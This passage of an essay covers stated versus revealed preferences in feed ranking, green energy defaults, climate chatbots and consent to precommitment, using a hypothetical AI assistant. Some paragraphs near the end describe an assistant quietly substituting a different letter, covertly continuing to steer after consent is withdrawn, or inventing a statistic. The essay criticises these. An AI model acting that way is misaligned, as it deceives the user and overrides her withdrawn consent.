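People also seem to ask for more variety when they think about what a feed should be like in general. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. When asked to divide ten coins to show what they wanted in an ideal feed, all of them gave low-quality news at most one coin, but they all interacted with such news in a one-minute test. In an interview, each arranged 15 real Facebook posts into a feed for an invented person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Their feeds favored trustworthy sources and mixed political viewpoints about as much as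 a feed that ranked the same posts by engagement.

Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that stated preferences needn't produce echo chambers, but I think it shows something narrower. Milli's participants said what they wanted to see themselves, while Kim's were designing for someone else, and people may recommend a balanced mix of news that they wouldn't choose to read. The 15 posts were also politically mixed to begin with.

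### Asking about values instead of posts

No platform can ask people about every post. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) asked about broad values instead. They used 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, achievement, independent thought, novelty and pleasure. A language model labels the values each post expresses, and the feed ranks posts by the weights the user gives those values. Users can give a value a negative weight to see fewer posts that express it.

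In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues re-ranked participants' own Twitter feeds and tested whether they could tell the re-ranked feed from the original. Participants could, although it got harder as they combined more values. Across 188 feeds, the new rankings were nearly uncorrelated with the original ones, with an average correlation of 0.06.

This tests whether the controls work, but it doesn't show whether people are better off using them. Recognizing a feed as one's own is still useful, because a user who sees no connection between her settings and her feed can't tell when the platform ignores those settings. The method also leaves room for people whose ideals aren't especially worthy. Sugden's Jane, for example, could sincerely choose to give pleasure more weight.

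People can also explain their preferences in conversation. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared feeds based on interviews with feeds based on a structured form. Participants didn't prefer either kind overall, but they had stronger feelings about the interview feeds, both for and against. An interview can bring out preferences that a form misses, but misunderstandings may also make the resulting feed worse than one based on a form.

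### What Meta has deployed

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) describes a change to how Facebook ranks Reels, its short videos. Every day Facebook asks randomly chosen users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. A model learns to predict these ratings, and Facebook gives videos with high predicted ratings a modest boost. When Facebook's earlier rules identified a video as matching a user's interests, the user agreed only 48.3 percent of the time. In a test with more than 10 million people, the new model increased high survey ratings by 5.4 percent and total engagement by 5.2 percent.

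A feed can therefore ask people for their preferences and still increase engagement, at least when the question is about interests. But a person can be very interested in celebrity gossip and still wish she spent less time on it, and Facebook's question would record only her interest.

Another Meta team considered a question closer to what people would ideally want. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three surveys in 18 countries, with roughly 59,000 to 76,000 responses to each. One asked whether a video was worth the user's time, another whether it matched their interests, and the third how likely they were to return for more posts like it. The team favored the third because its answers best predicted whether people came back the next day. But Ruth might truthfully answer "very likely" about videos she would love to give up, and the survey would then treat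 a prediction of her behavior as a preference.

Kleinberg's model offers Meta a partial defense. In the model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so returning is better evidence of benefit than scrolling for a long time. But it is still weak evidence, because the user in the table keeps returning whether her net benefit is 7 or 1. People also open apps out of habit, which the model omits.

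Instagram gave users more direct control in June 2026 by letting them choose topics for their main feed, based on what they do in the app, according to Hutchinson's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (2026). *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) notes that they can't ask for more posts from the accounts they follow. Later that month, Instagram was testing new features and ways to reach the controls, but still wasn't meeting some of users' biggest requests, according to Hutchinson's *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (2026). Users can change the topics of their recommendations more easily than they can reduce the number of recommendations.

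### Who pays for lost engagement

In Khambatta's experiment, the share of people choosing the recommended article fell from 52 to 40 percent, a relative drop of 23 percent. If a feed lost that much engagement, a company that sells advertising would lose revenue, and so would people who make sensational posts for a living. People who make the posts that users think they should read would gain. Users would lose some enjoyment, since participants in the experiment enjoyed the ideal articles less.

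A company could recover some of the loss by charging its users. Khambatta's participants said they would pay 35 cents a month more for ideal recommendations, but they weren't spending real money, and almost half the people in a pilot study would have paid nothing. An advertising-funded platform can't easily make money from its users' approval, and if it makes its feed less tempting, users may spend their time on rival platforms that haven't done the same.

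Platforms will therefore probably adopt the kinds of stated preference that also raise engagement, as Meta has. They have much less reason to show article B to someone who would click on A. A legal right to a feed without profiling doesn't solve this, because such a feed can't use her ideals either.

### When the rest of the system keeps learning

A platform that deliberately gives up some engagement may still not get the result it wants. In spring 2022, the Chinese app that Luo and colleagues studied tried to get people off their phones at night by having 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the system raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the feed, so nobody got more than one boosted video.

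Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher among those selected for the reminders, though only 18 percent of them saw one. It was still 3.6 percent higher eight weeks after the campaign ended.

Their explanation is that users who watched a celebrity tell them to go to bed showed an interest in celebrities that the system had underestimated, so it recommended more entertainment, including games, anime and sports. The changes in people's feeds fit this account. But the effect is surprisingly large for one short video, and I would want to see it replicated before relying on its size.

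The campaign points to a risk for feeds ranked by stated preferences, although it didn't rank anything that way and nobody asked these users whether they wanted to sleep. Suppose Ruth asks for cooking videos to help her stop ordering food late. If the feed adds her request to an engagement model that keeps updating, the model may learn that she watches food videos at 11:20 and start showing her noodles.

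### What a long field experiment would have to measure

None of these experiments followed people for months while a feed served their stated preferences. To test whether such a feed helps, a platform could randomly assign users to a feed ranked by engagement, one that also uses their interests, or one that gives substantial weight to what they would ideally see. It would have to run all three long enough for the system to adapt and keep measuring afterward, since the sleep reminders' effects outlasted the campaign by weeks.

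Asking people whether they feel better off wouldn't be enough, for the same reason that Khambatta's ratings are hard to interpret. The researchers would have to check whether people who want to sleep more do sleep more, and whether people who want to scroll less do so without just moving to another app. They would also have to track people who quit, because in Kleinberg's model a user may leave when the feed becomes too moreish, and a survey of those who remain would miss her.

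The effects of single posts may not add up over time. Milli and colleagues found that people felt worse about their political opponents right after reading the tweets the algorithm chose. But they also cite a study of Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on how people felt about the two sides in general.

Ranking may also change what people post, which that study couldn't capture. If angry posts stopped reaching large audiences, some people would write fewer of them. An experiment that assigned individual users to different feeds would miss most of this, because their friends and favorite creators would still be writing for everyone else's feed. To measure it, the platform would have to change the ranking for whole regions or language communities and compare what people there wrote as well as what they read.

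## Green defaults and nudges toward moral ideals

Ruth's late-night noodles are mostly her own affair. Suppose she also tells her assistant that she wants to do less harm to the climate. The assistant could move her to a renewable electricity contract, fill her grocery cart with lower-carbon food, or remind her to turn down the heating. She would spend more or be less comfortable, and nearly all the benefit would go to other people.

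Green defaults need a different justification from nudges that protect people from their own mistakes. The car buyer who neglected her future fuel bills harmed herself, whereas burning coal for electricity harms others, which economists call an externality. Sunstein suggests that choice engines could also take account of externalities, and might nudge or even require consumers to do so. Mill's rule is less of an obstacle here, because it lets society use power over people to prevent harm to others. But the test can no longer be whether people are "better off, as judged by themselves", because a green default can leave a household slightly worse off and still be worth having. The test has to be whether the benefit to others justifies the loss, taking into account who bears it.

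People may also profess a moral goal partly for show. Few people would admire Ruth for giving up noodles at 11:20, but she may want her friends to think she cares about the planet. According to *Towards environmentally sustainable human behaviour*, Germans said for many years that they would use green energy if someone offered it, yet fewer than 1 percent chose it. Either they didn't mean it or they never got round to switching.

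### Making green electricity the default

Ebeling and Lotz (2015), in *Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs*, ran a randomized trial with a German energy supplier on nearly 42,000 households shopping for an electricity contract on its website. Each household chose a level of customer service and indicated with a checkbox whether it wanted 100 percent renewable energy. The box started out empty for half of the households and ticked for the other half. Clicking the box immediately changed the displayed price.

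About 69 percent of people bought green energy when the box was already ticked, compared with about 7 percent when they had to tick it themselves. Green energy cost an extra 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Lotz puts that at about €10 a year for an average household in Scientific American's *The Power of the Nudge to Change Our Energy Future*, while Stanford University's *Stanford researcher identifies strategy to guide consumers to green energy choices* gives about $21. Both amounts are small, and Lotz warned against assuming that the result would hold where green energy costs more. IIIEE, an institute at Lund University, summarized a later British experiment that challenged most of the laboratory evidence on green defaults and advised against generalizing from one setting to another.

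The Swiss evidence covers more people over a longer time. *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults* (Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann, 2021) examines two electricity suppliers that moved existing customers to a slightly more expensive renewable package unless they opted out, one in 2009 and the other in 2016. Together the suppliers served about 234,000 households and 9,000 businesses, according to the University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change*.

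| Customers | On conventional power before | On conventional power after | Still green in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A, households | 97% | 15% | 80% |
| Supplier A, small and medium businesses | 97% | 23% | 71% |
| Supplier B, households | 98.8% | 11% | No figure |
| Supplier B, small and medium businesses | 99.3% | 15.3% | No figure |

Nobody randomized these customers, but it is hard to think of anything other than the default that would move more than 80 percent of households at once. Liebe and his colleagues also looked for moral licensing, in which people who have done one good thing feel free to do something worse. They found no sign in six years of data that customers used more electricity because it was clean.

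They calculated that a default this effective would save about 45 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in Germany. The true figure would depend on how much carbon dioxide the replaced power emitted, and on whether signing up more green customers increases renewable generation or only relabels existing power.

### Whether the people who stay agree

Some customers may simply have missed the ticked box. To check, Ebeling and Lotz had 290 American online workers make an imaginary purchase on the same screens. Of those who ended up with green energy by default, 84 percent could recall their choice afterward. If German buyers were equally attentive, inattention would account for about 11 of the 69 percentage points. That would leave 58 percent who knew what they were buying, still far above the 7 percent who chose green energy without the default. But people can remember a choice right after making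 it without endorsing it.

Voting records suggest that the default did more than help environmentalists act on their beliefs. When households had to tick the box to get green energy, green contracts were more common in counties where the Green Party did well. When they had to untick it to refuse, nearly a third of buyers still did so, but refusal was no longer linked to how a county voted.

Lotz's explanation is that people can easily find excuses for not choosing green energy, but actively refusing it conflicts with their self-image. If so, the default makes people who profess an ideal either act on it or actively reject it. A household that pays €10 to avoid feeling selfish still helps the climate, though perhaps not out of concern for it.

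The default may also create the preference it seems to satisfy. *Enhanced "Green Nudging"* cites an experiment by Daniel Pichert and Konstantinos Katsikopoulos in which people wanted more money to give up a green default than they would have paid to get it. Experiments with coffee mugs found the same effect. Asking customers whether they are happy with the green contract they already have will therefore exaggerate how many wanted one before they were enrolled.

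Ghesla, Grieder and Schubert (2019), in *Nudging the Poor and the Rich*, tried to find out which electricity contracts customers would choose without a default. In 2013 the only electricity supplier in a medium-sized Swiss city introduced five contracts, ranging from cheap and conventional to expensive and very green. It assigned every customer to a fairly green contract in the middle of the range and informed them by letter. Customers could switch by phone, email, post or online, but four years later over 75 percent still had the default. The researchers then surveyed a random sample of customers, listing the same five contracts with none preselected, and received 1,362 complete replies.

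Of the 892 respondents who had the default contract, only 31 percent picked it. Another 42 percent wanted a cheaper contract, and 28 percent wanted a greener one.

These answers are an imprecise measure of what people would buy. Among respondents who had already switched away from the default, only 60 percent picked the contract they had. Most of the others had a cheap contract but said they would choose a greener one. They may have changed their minds, but they didn't have to pay for the contract they picked in the survey, and the pattern would also fit people saying they would choose greener contracts than they would pay for. If so, the share of default customers who would rather pay less is probably above 42 percent.

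With no default, 53 percent of all respondents in the same Swiss survey chose the middle contract or a greener one, compared with the German opt-in figure of 7 percent. The two countries had different prices and the Swiss answers were hypothetical, but the contrast suggests that many people who never opt in would say yes if asked directly. A utility would have trouble getting an answer from every customer, but Ruth's assistant could ask her, "Green power would cost you about €10 more a year. Do you want it?"

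### Who pays for a green default

Preferences in the Swiss city varied with income. The table covers customers who had the default contract.

| Monthly household income, in Swiss francs | Would choose cheaper | Would choose the default | Would choose greener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6,000 | 50% | 25% | 26% |
| 6,001 to 10,000 | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| Over 10,000 | 34% | 34% | 32% |

Poorer and less educated customers tended to know less about the contracts, found the choice more complicated and put it off more often. They were also more likely to take the default as a recommendation. Levy thinks people who do this are often reasoning sensibly. But the Swiss default was greener and more expensive than many of these customers wanted, so it misled anyone who took it as advice about what suited their budget.

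Ghesla and colleagues call the default a hidden tax on the poor. They estimate that, among the city's roughly 50,000 households, those that would have preferred a cheaper contract overpaid by a total of about $400,000 a year. About 27 percent of households were in that position, and they overpaid by an average of about $29 each. The default avoided about 4,000 tons of emissions a year, so the overpayment came to about $100 per ton, which is within the range of estimates they cite for the damage a ton does.

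The average combines two very different groups. Customers who would have chosen the cheapest contract overpaid by about $61,000 and avoided 3,892 tons, or $16 a ton. Customers who would have chosen the second cheapest overpaid by about $337,000 and avoided only 155 tons, or more than $2,000 a ton, because that contract was already nearly as clean as the default. A default one step cheaper would have kept most of the climate benefit at a much lower cost. The researchers didn't know the cheapest contract's exact sources and assumed it was all coal, so they probably overstated its emissions, but even a large error would leave the first group's cost per ton far below the second's.

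An AI system could set a different default for each household, or explain the one it sets. *Beyond Standard Defaults* (2026) tested "reason defaults", which come with reasons for choosing each option. In three studies of green products, people chose the green option more often than with an ordinary default, because they felt less pushed. Earlier research had found that such defaults also help people whose interests differ from the majority's to choose a different option, which is what the poorer Swiss customers needed.

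### What climate nudges achieve on average

Most attempts to change behavior for the climate are much less successful than these defaults. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalyzed 144 estimates from 91 field studies of information, appeals, comparisons with other people, nudges and other measures that didn't pay people to change. The average effect was 0.093 standard deviations in the green direction before correction for publication bias and zero after it. With the correction, the data were 63.5 times as likely if the true average was zero as if it wasn't.

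That result depends heavily on the method of correction. The analysis averaged several statistical models, weighting each by how well it predicted the data, and nearly all the weight went to one. This model takes the trend that small studies report larger effects than big ones and extends it to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Missing studies could produce that trend, but so could real differences between large and small projects. For example, a researcher can talk to 50 households in person but can probably only send letters to 50,000, so the smaller project may have a larger effect.

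When Hardaker and colleagues dropped models of this kind and used only those that estimate how many unsuccessful results went unpublished, the average effect was 0.064 and the evidence was inconclusive. For recycling, the conclusion reversed, from odds of about 4.5 to 1 against any average effect under the first method to about 28 to 1 in favor under the second.

Only 11 of the 144 estimates were for nudges. The main correction lowered their average from 0.352 to 0.169, with a plausible range from zero to 0.452. The data favored an effect by less than 2 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

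The reanalysis undermines the hope that information, appeals and comparisons will together produce large cuts in emissions, but it doesn't refute the evidence for electricity defaults. Publication bias can't explain a difference between 7 and 69 percent in a randomized trial of this size, though it could make such trials look more typical than they are. Defaults also require only one decision, or none, while energy-saving campaigns depend on people repeatedly switching things off.

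### Chatbots that promote greener behavior

AI might improve on the average campaign by suggesting specific changes to each person. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 233 students in Beijing dormitories. A chatbot sent every student a report on their electricity and hot water use each week for five weeks. One group got the report as text and another as an image. A third got the image plus suggestions that a language model had written for each student, such as taking a slightly shorter shower, with an estimate of what the change would save.

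Students with personal suggestions used 32.4 percent less electricity than before the trial, compared with 14.1 percent less in the text group and 16.0 percent less in the image group. The difference between the personal suggestion and text groups amounts to about 20 kilowatt-hours per room over the five weeks. Hot water use fell by 14.1 percent with personal suggestions, 4.3 percent with text and 11.5 percent with images, but these differences could be due to chance.

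The personal messages mostly added practical advice. Planning made up 19.2 percent of their content, compared with 0.4 percent in the other groups. The predicted effect was also larger for students who cared more about the environment to begin with. This is encouraging for Ruth, because it suggests the messages helped people act on an ideal they already had.

I would still wait for a larger trial. Only 169 students remained in the electricity analysis, fewer than 60 per group, and small studies are the ones Hardaker and colleagues give most reason to distrust. In their data, studies with fewer than 100 people per group reported an average effect of 0.335 before correction, and those with more than 500 reported 0.028. The meters also covered whole rooms, so roommates outside the trial affected the results.

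Other trials measured what people thought or intended. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, 1,947 people described their main reservation about climate change, such as a belief that it has natural causes or a feeling of being overwhelmed. Talking to an AI about this reservation made them significantly less convinced of it, while reading about the scientific consensus did not. Both improved their general attitudes to climate action.

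*Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) reports that people who used a personalized chatbot became better than a control group at ranking climate actions by impact, and more willing to take feasible, high-impact actions. But their better knowledge didn't explain their greater willingness. The personalized chatbot also didn't raise willingness significantly more than an ordinary one.

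Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes reported a less encouraging result in *From Synthetic to Human* (2025). They tested chatbots and written statements on 1,200 people and on AI simulations of people, using several strategies, including moral appeals and asking people to think about their future selves. The simulated people changed their views considerably, but the real people barely did. A developer who tested green messages only on simulated users would therefore greatly overestimate the messages' effect on real people.

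None of these three trials metered anyone's energy use. Even when an AI changes behavior, as in the experiment on charitable giving, the change may not last.

### People who would pay not to hear about it

Sunstein notes that some households would pay not to get reports on their energy use, relying on a study by Hunt Allcott and Judd Kessler. On average, people in the study would pay to get the reports. Allcott and Kessler proposed sending reports only to households likely to produce large gains, and letting those households opt out.

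If only the recipients' interests matter, the reports should go to the households that want them. Deciding who should get them is harder when other people also benefit.

| Household | Value of the report to the household | Climate damage it would prevent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $3 | $1 | $4 |
| Bob | −$2 | $5 | $3 |
| Carl | −$6 | $1 | −$5 |

A system that followed people's wishes would send a report only to Ann. A system that counted everybody's welfare would also send one to Bob, who would be worse off for the sake of others. Neither would send one to Carl, although a campaign judged by energy savings would.

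Bob may care about the climate and still hate the reports. He might gladly accept a green contract but never want to hear about his electricity again. Unlike a utility that sends everyone the same letter, an assistant that knew this could make the green contract his default instead of sending him reports.

### Whether nudges displace stronger policies

Some critics think that even successful green nudges do harm by displacing taxes and regulation. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argued in 2022 that behavioral scientists had focused on changing individuals and neglected the systems they live in, which suited companies that opposed regulation. The historian Trevor Jackson, whom Sunstein quotes in his November 2026 reply, makes the broader charge in the New York Review of Books that behavioral economics gave the Democratic Party a way to avoid politics. He says that "a lot of calorie counts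 got displayed" during a decade or more without meaningful action on climate change or inequality.

Sunstein replies that he has not seen a nudge crowd out a stronger measure "even *once*" in North America or Europe. From 2009 to 2012 he ran the White House office that reviews regulations, and he says the government issued more than 2,000 regulations in that time. The vast majority had nothing to do with nudging, and they included strong rules on climate. Governments can have both fuel economy labels and fuel economy standards, and in his view cigarettes remain legal because most people oppose a ban, not because the packets carry warnings.

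Sunstein has the stronger case on the history, since those rules contradict the claim of "no meaningful action". But the fact that he hasn't seen crowding out is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. An official sees the rules that a government issues, but can't observe a carbon tax that would have passed if voters hadn't believed an easier measure would be enough.

In 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein reported six experiments testing that belief, including one with people involved in policymaking. Participants supported a carbon tax less when they could also support a green energy default. When the researchers disclosed how little the default would achieve, the drop disappeared, and people still liked the default. This is evidence against Sunstein's position, but it concerns opinions in a survey and doesn't show that any legislature has dropped a tax because of a nudge. The effect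 of disclosure also suggests that governments could address the problem by publishing realistic estimates of what their nudges will do.

The critics can also point out that the Swiss default was easier to introduce than a tax partly because its costs were hard to see. Ghesla and colleagues think a tax would probably be more efficient but is harder to pass, partly because voters can see what it costs and who pays. A carbon tax would take money from poorer households too, but they would know about it, and the government could use the revenue to compensate them.

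## Who can authorize the steering

Even a steerer with good aims and effective methods may need permission. A legislature has to pass a carbon tax, but the Swiss electricity supplier moved its customers to a more expensive contract by sending them a letter. A steerer could claim permission because the person agrees now, agreed earlier or would agree if asked, or because a public decision applies to everyone.

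Present consent is the most straightforward of these. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives two examples. A guest may take home an ornament if his host has offered it to him, and a surgeon may perform a potentially fatal operation if the patient has agreed to it. Similarly, if Ruth says yes to a nightly message, the assistant may send it. Her consent doesn't cover methods she hasn't heard about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most medical ethicists also think that consent obtained by manipulation is invalid. Pressure from an employer or insurer may undermine consent too.

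When a patient is unconscious and waiting would be dangerous, doctors rely on what he would have agreed to. Ruth's assistant can ask her, so a prediction of her answer can justify only small decisions, perhaps holding back a reminder while she is on the phone. An assistant that relied on its predictions for anything larger would be deciding for itself whether it had permission.

A public decision can justify measures that some people never agreed to, such as a tax or a green default that costs households a little to benefit others. It can't replace Ruth's own consent, because she may be in the minority.

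### Ulysses, Ahab and the earlier self

Earlier consent is the hardest kind to judge, because it may conflict with what the person says now. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. When he hears the song and orders them to release him, they row on. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust.

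They have good reasons to trust his earlier order. He predicted that he would ask for release and told them to refuse. If they obeyed the later order, he would die and could never change his mind back. And they will untie him as soon as the ship has passed the island. Ruth also foresaw what she would want at 11:20, but eating a bowl of noodles wouldn't be fatal, and she can start again the next day.

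The economist Thomas Schelling came to doubt that the earlier self deserves this trust. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) describes a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith cauterizes the stump of his leg. Ahab understands what is about to happen and begs them not to do it. Schelling first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterward. Then he wondered what his thanks would prove, since the man who gives them is no longer in pain. If his other leg needed burning too, he might take his thanks back for fear that the sailors would do it again. Schelling concluded that he couldn't weigh an hour of agony against a life, and that he was only taking sides when he supported the sailors.

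The same difficulty arises when less is at stake. Schelling points out that he writes about getting up in the morning only when he is awake, so nobody speaks for the self who would rather stay in bed. Likewise, Ruth is neither tired nor hungry when she gives the assistant its instructions at breakfast. Schelling mentions the philosopher Jon Elster's proposal to favor the self who plans. That would favor Ruth in the morning, because she makes arrangements against Ruth at night, who makes none in return. But being the better planner doesn't obviously make her wishes more important.

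In *Binding the Self*, Franklin-Hall (2023) argues that an agreement like Ulysses's has authority only if what the person said then expresses the values she still has better than what she says now. If Ruth still cares in March about sleeping well, her January instruction may express that better than a request she makes while looking at a menu. If she has decided that noodles are one of the few pleasures of a hard month, the January instruction no longer binds her. This seems like the right test, though an assistant could hardly apply it from one message at 11:20.

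The case for binding people is stronger in psychiatry. *Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care* defends agreements in which people with severe episodic illness who have relapsed before arrange in advance for treatment they may later refuse. One of its arguments is that competence comes in degrees, so a patient may be competent when she refuses treatment but less so than when she signed. Ruth may be a slightly worse judge at 11:20 p.m. than at breakfast, but if that were enough to overrule her, almost everyone's late-night decisions could be overruled.

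American law, as Schelling described it in 1982, does little for people who want to bind themselves. A guest at a weight-loss camp can't legally require the managers to keep him there once he asks to leave. He can agree to pay them only if they succeed in keeping him, but he can't sue them for letting him go. A binding promise needs a second party, who can release the person who made it. Someone who promises himself never to smoke is his own second party, so he can release himself whenever he wants a cigarette. The law relies mainly on delay, and on rules such as issuing marriage licenses only in the daytime. These stop people from acting on impulses that pass before the wait is over.

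### How many people want to be bound

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to test the demand for precommitment. They offered 710 customers a savings account that locked their money away until they reached a date or a savings goal they had chosen. It paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary account. Customers could withdraw early for a documented medical emergency, death in the family or move out of the area, but nobody withdrew any money early in the first six months.

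Marketers visited the customers in person to explain the offer, and 202 customers, or 28 percent, opened an account. After a year, the customers picked for the offer, including those who declined it, had added an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more to their savings at the bank than a control group had, or about 80 percent of their starting balance. This average is imprecise, and it wasn't significantly larger than the gain in a third group, which got a similar visit but no offer of a locked account. But customers picked for the offer were about 6 percentage points more likely than the third group to have increased their savings at all.

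Half of the new accounts never held more than the 100-peso opening deposit. Within the year, 110 accounts reached the date their owners had chosen. Customers withdrew the money from only one and kept the rest locked for another term. They seem to have approved of the restriction after trying it, although a customer with only 100 pesos in the account may not have cared much whether it stayed locked.

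Since 72 percent refused even after a personal visit, a bank or an assistant shouldn't assume that people want to be bound. Some of those who refused may still have had trouble saving. They may not have recognized their own weakness, or they may have recognized it and still had sensible reasons to refuse. Using a standard model of present bias, *How are Preferences For Commitment Revealed?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) shows that people are unlikely to want binding commitments when the future is uncertain. A farmer who may need cash for seed in June, for example, has a good reason to refuse a lock on his savings, even if he struggles to save.

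Accepting an offer is ambiguous too. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, a later version of the same paper, Carrera and colleagues report a gym attendance experiment with 1,248 people. About half of those who took a contract committing them to go more often also took one committing them to go less often, which a lack of self-control can't easily explain. Taking a contract had little to do with how inconsistent people's choices were over time, and people wanted the contracts less after learning about such inconsistency. They estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off overall.

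The Philippine results fit the self-control explanation better, at least for women. Women whose answers to questions about money suggested present bias were 16 percentage points more likely to open the account. But some customers may have wanted to protect their savings from relatives. *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent more on sewing machines, kitchen appliances and similar goods when they could have their own account.

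People who need a commitment may choose a bad one. *When Commitment Fails* studied another Philippine account, with fixed installments and a penalty that customers set for themselves. Savings rose substantially on average. But the paper argues on theoretical grounds that commitment can harm people who only partly understand their own weakness, because they might set a penalty too small to change their behavior and then have to pay it.

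These findings weaken Rizzo and Whitman's suggestion to identify who wants help by seeing who takes up self-control techniques. If the assistant proposes a ten o'clock log-out, Ruth may tap "yes" only to be agreeable.

### Ruth changes her mind in March

Suppose that in January Ruth authorized a nightly reminder and the ten o'clock log-out. At 11:20 one Thursday in March, she tells the assistant to stop. She may be giving in to temptation or she may have changed her mind, and the assistant can't tell which.

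| Response | If she is giving in | If she has changed her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Comply immediately | The arrangement fails just when she wanted it to work | She gets what she wants |
| Remind her once, then comply | She may reconsider | She reads one unwelcome sentence |
| Keep the log-out until morning | The arrangement works | She can't use the app for one night, against her will |

The assistant should normally remind her once and then comply. It should impose a delay only if she chose that delay in advance.

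A single reminder does little harm, even if the assistant has misread her. The assistant might say, "In January you asked me to log you out at ten. Do you want me to stop for tonight or for good?" *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) tested similar responses in an experiment where participants worked with an AI assistant on a letter supporting an investment, then told it to write a cancellation letter. In one version, the assistant asked whether they wanted to hear its view or go straight ahead, and gave advice only if they wanted it. Piumsomboon proposes a comparable "friction gate", which asks for confirmation before someone overrides the rest days in her own plan.

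Another version of the assistant in the investment experiment supplied a substitute letter without saying that it differed from what the participant had requested. The equivalent for Ruth would be an assistant that agreed to stop but kept moving the soup up the menu. That would be worse than an open refusal, because she would think that withdrawing her consent had ended the steering.

Delaying needs a stronger justification than reminding, because it overrules Ruth for a night. *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt, 2017) borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Someone who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to the candy cabinet, but can have it back on 24 hours' notice. His partner can refuse him tonight, yet he remains in control, because he set the terms and can end them. If Ruth set similar terms in January, the assistant may keep her logged out until morning, unless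 she is ill or hasn't eaten. If she didn't, it has no right to impose a delay because it thinks she is weak at 11:20.

Any delay should cover only the log-out. The assistant should stop its reminders and arguments at once, because continuing to argue with someone who has told it to stop puts pressure on them.

The delay also needs a rule for what happens if Ruth says nothing the next morning. The assistant could require her to repeat her request at a calmer hour, or it could let the request take effect. Neither rule is neutral, because the first favors what she wanted in January and the second favors what she wanted at 11:20. Letting the request take effect is better here, because the assistant needs her permission to steer her and she can easily restart the arrangement. The assistant could ask her once, at lunch, whether she wants to restart it.

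### Agreeing to a goal and agreeing to a method

When Ruth says she wants to stop ordering late, she doesn't authorize everything that might stop her. A patient who wants to get well hasn't agreed to surgery, and a driver who enters an address in a GPS device hasn't agreed to let it lock the car doors until she arrives. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, distinguish ends from means in the same way for governments. Libertarian paternalism limits the ends governments may pursue, and nudging is a means of pursuing them, so officials have to justify the end and the means separately.

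Naming a goal plausibly permits the most obvious help, such as an occasional reminder. The assistant should get separate permission to log her out, read her bank statements, contact her sister or mention her father's diabetes. But if it asked before every message, she would soon stop reading the requests.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tests a compromise for AI agents that operate other software. The user approves a boundary, and the agent can act freely inside it but must ask again before going beyond it. In a trial with 16 people, about 42 percent of the agent's actions went ahead under permission the user had already given. Fifteen of the 16 preferred this to the usual prompts, which only three had said they read carefully. A boundary is probably easier to draw around files than around feelings, but Ruth could still approve messages about sleep and rule out messages about her family.

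Ruth might instead allow the guilt message. People sometimes agree to be tricked, as when they buy a ticket to a magic show. Suppose she says in January, "If nothing else works, make me feel guilty about Dad." She has picked the method, knows roughly how it will feel, and can cancel it. The message may still be manipulation by Noggle's definition, but she has much less reason to complain. Sunstein seems to allow for this when he writes that manipulative interventions are open to objection "certainly if people have not consented to them".

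The invented statistic is harder to authorize. If Ruth approves that particular lie, she won't believe it, so she can only give the assistant general permission to lie, which is similar to the open-ended permission that worried Bovens. General permission would also undermine her later decisions about whether to continue. If the assistant told her in March that it had halved her late orders, she couldn't trust the figure. Her consent might therefore cover some manipulation of what she eats, but it can't cover manipulation of her decision about whether to renew it.

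### What a public decision adds

A government can't agree on terms with each citizen, so Thaler and Sunstein adopt the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle. In its simplest form, the principle bans a government from choosing a policy that it couldn't or wouldn't defend publicly to its citizens. They argue that a government that adopts an indefensible policy risks embarrassment or worse if people find out. Their more important reason is that a government should respect the people it governs.

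The principle rules out policies that depend on secrecy but permits many others. It requires only that the government could defend a policy, and officials might be happy to defend a manipulative policy if they sincerely believed in it. Thaler and Sunstein, like Bovens, object to subliminal messages even if the government announces them.

Hansen and Jespersen conclude that publicity is not enough and that people's ability to recognize the nudge also matters. Like Rebonato, they add that freedom to refuse in principle may be of little use in practice.

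In *Nudge and Democracy*, Farrell (2011) summarizes a different objection he made with Cosma Shalizi, that nudging gives officials little feedback. People affected by a ban know about it and can complain, but people given an unsuitable default may never notice, so officials may not learn of the mistake.

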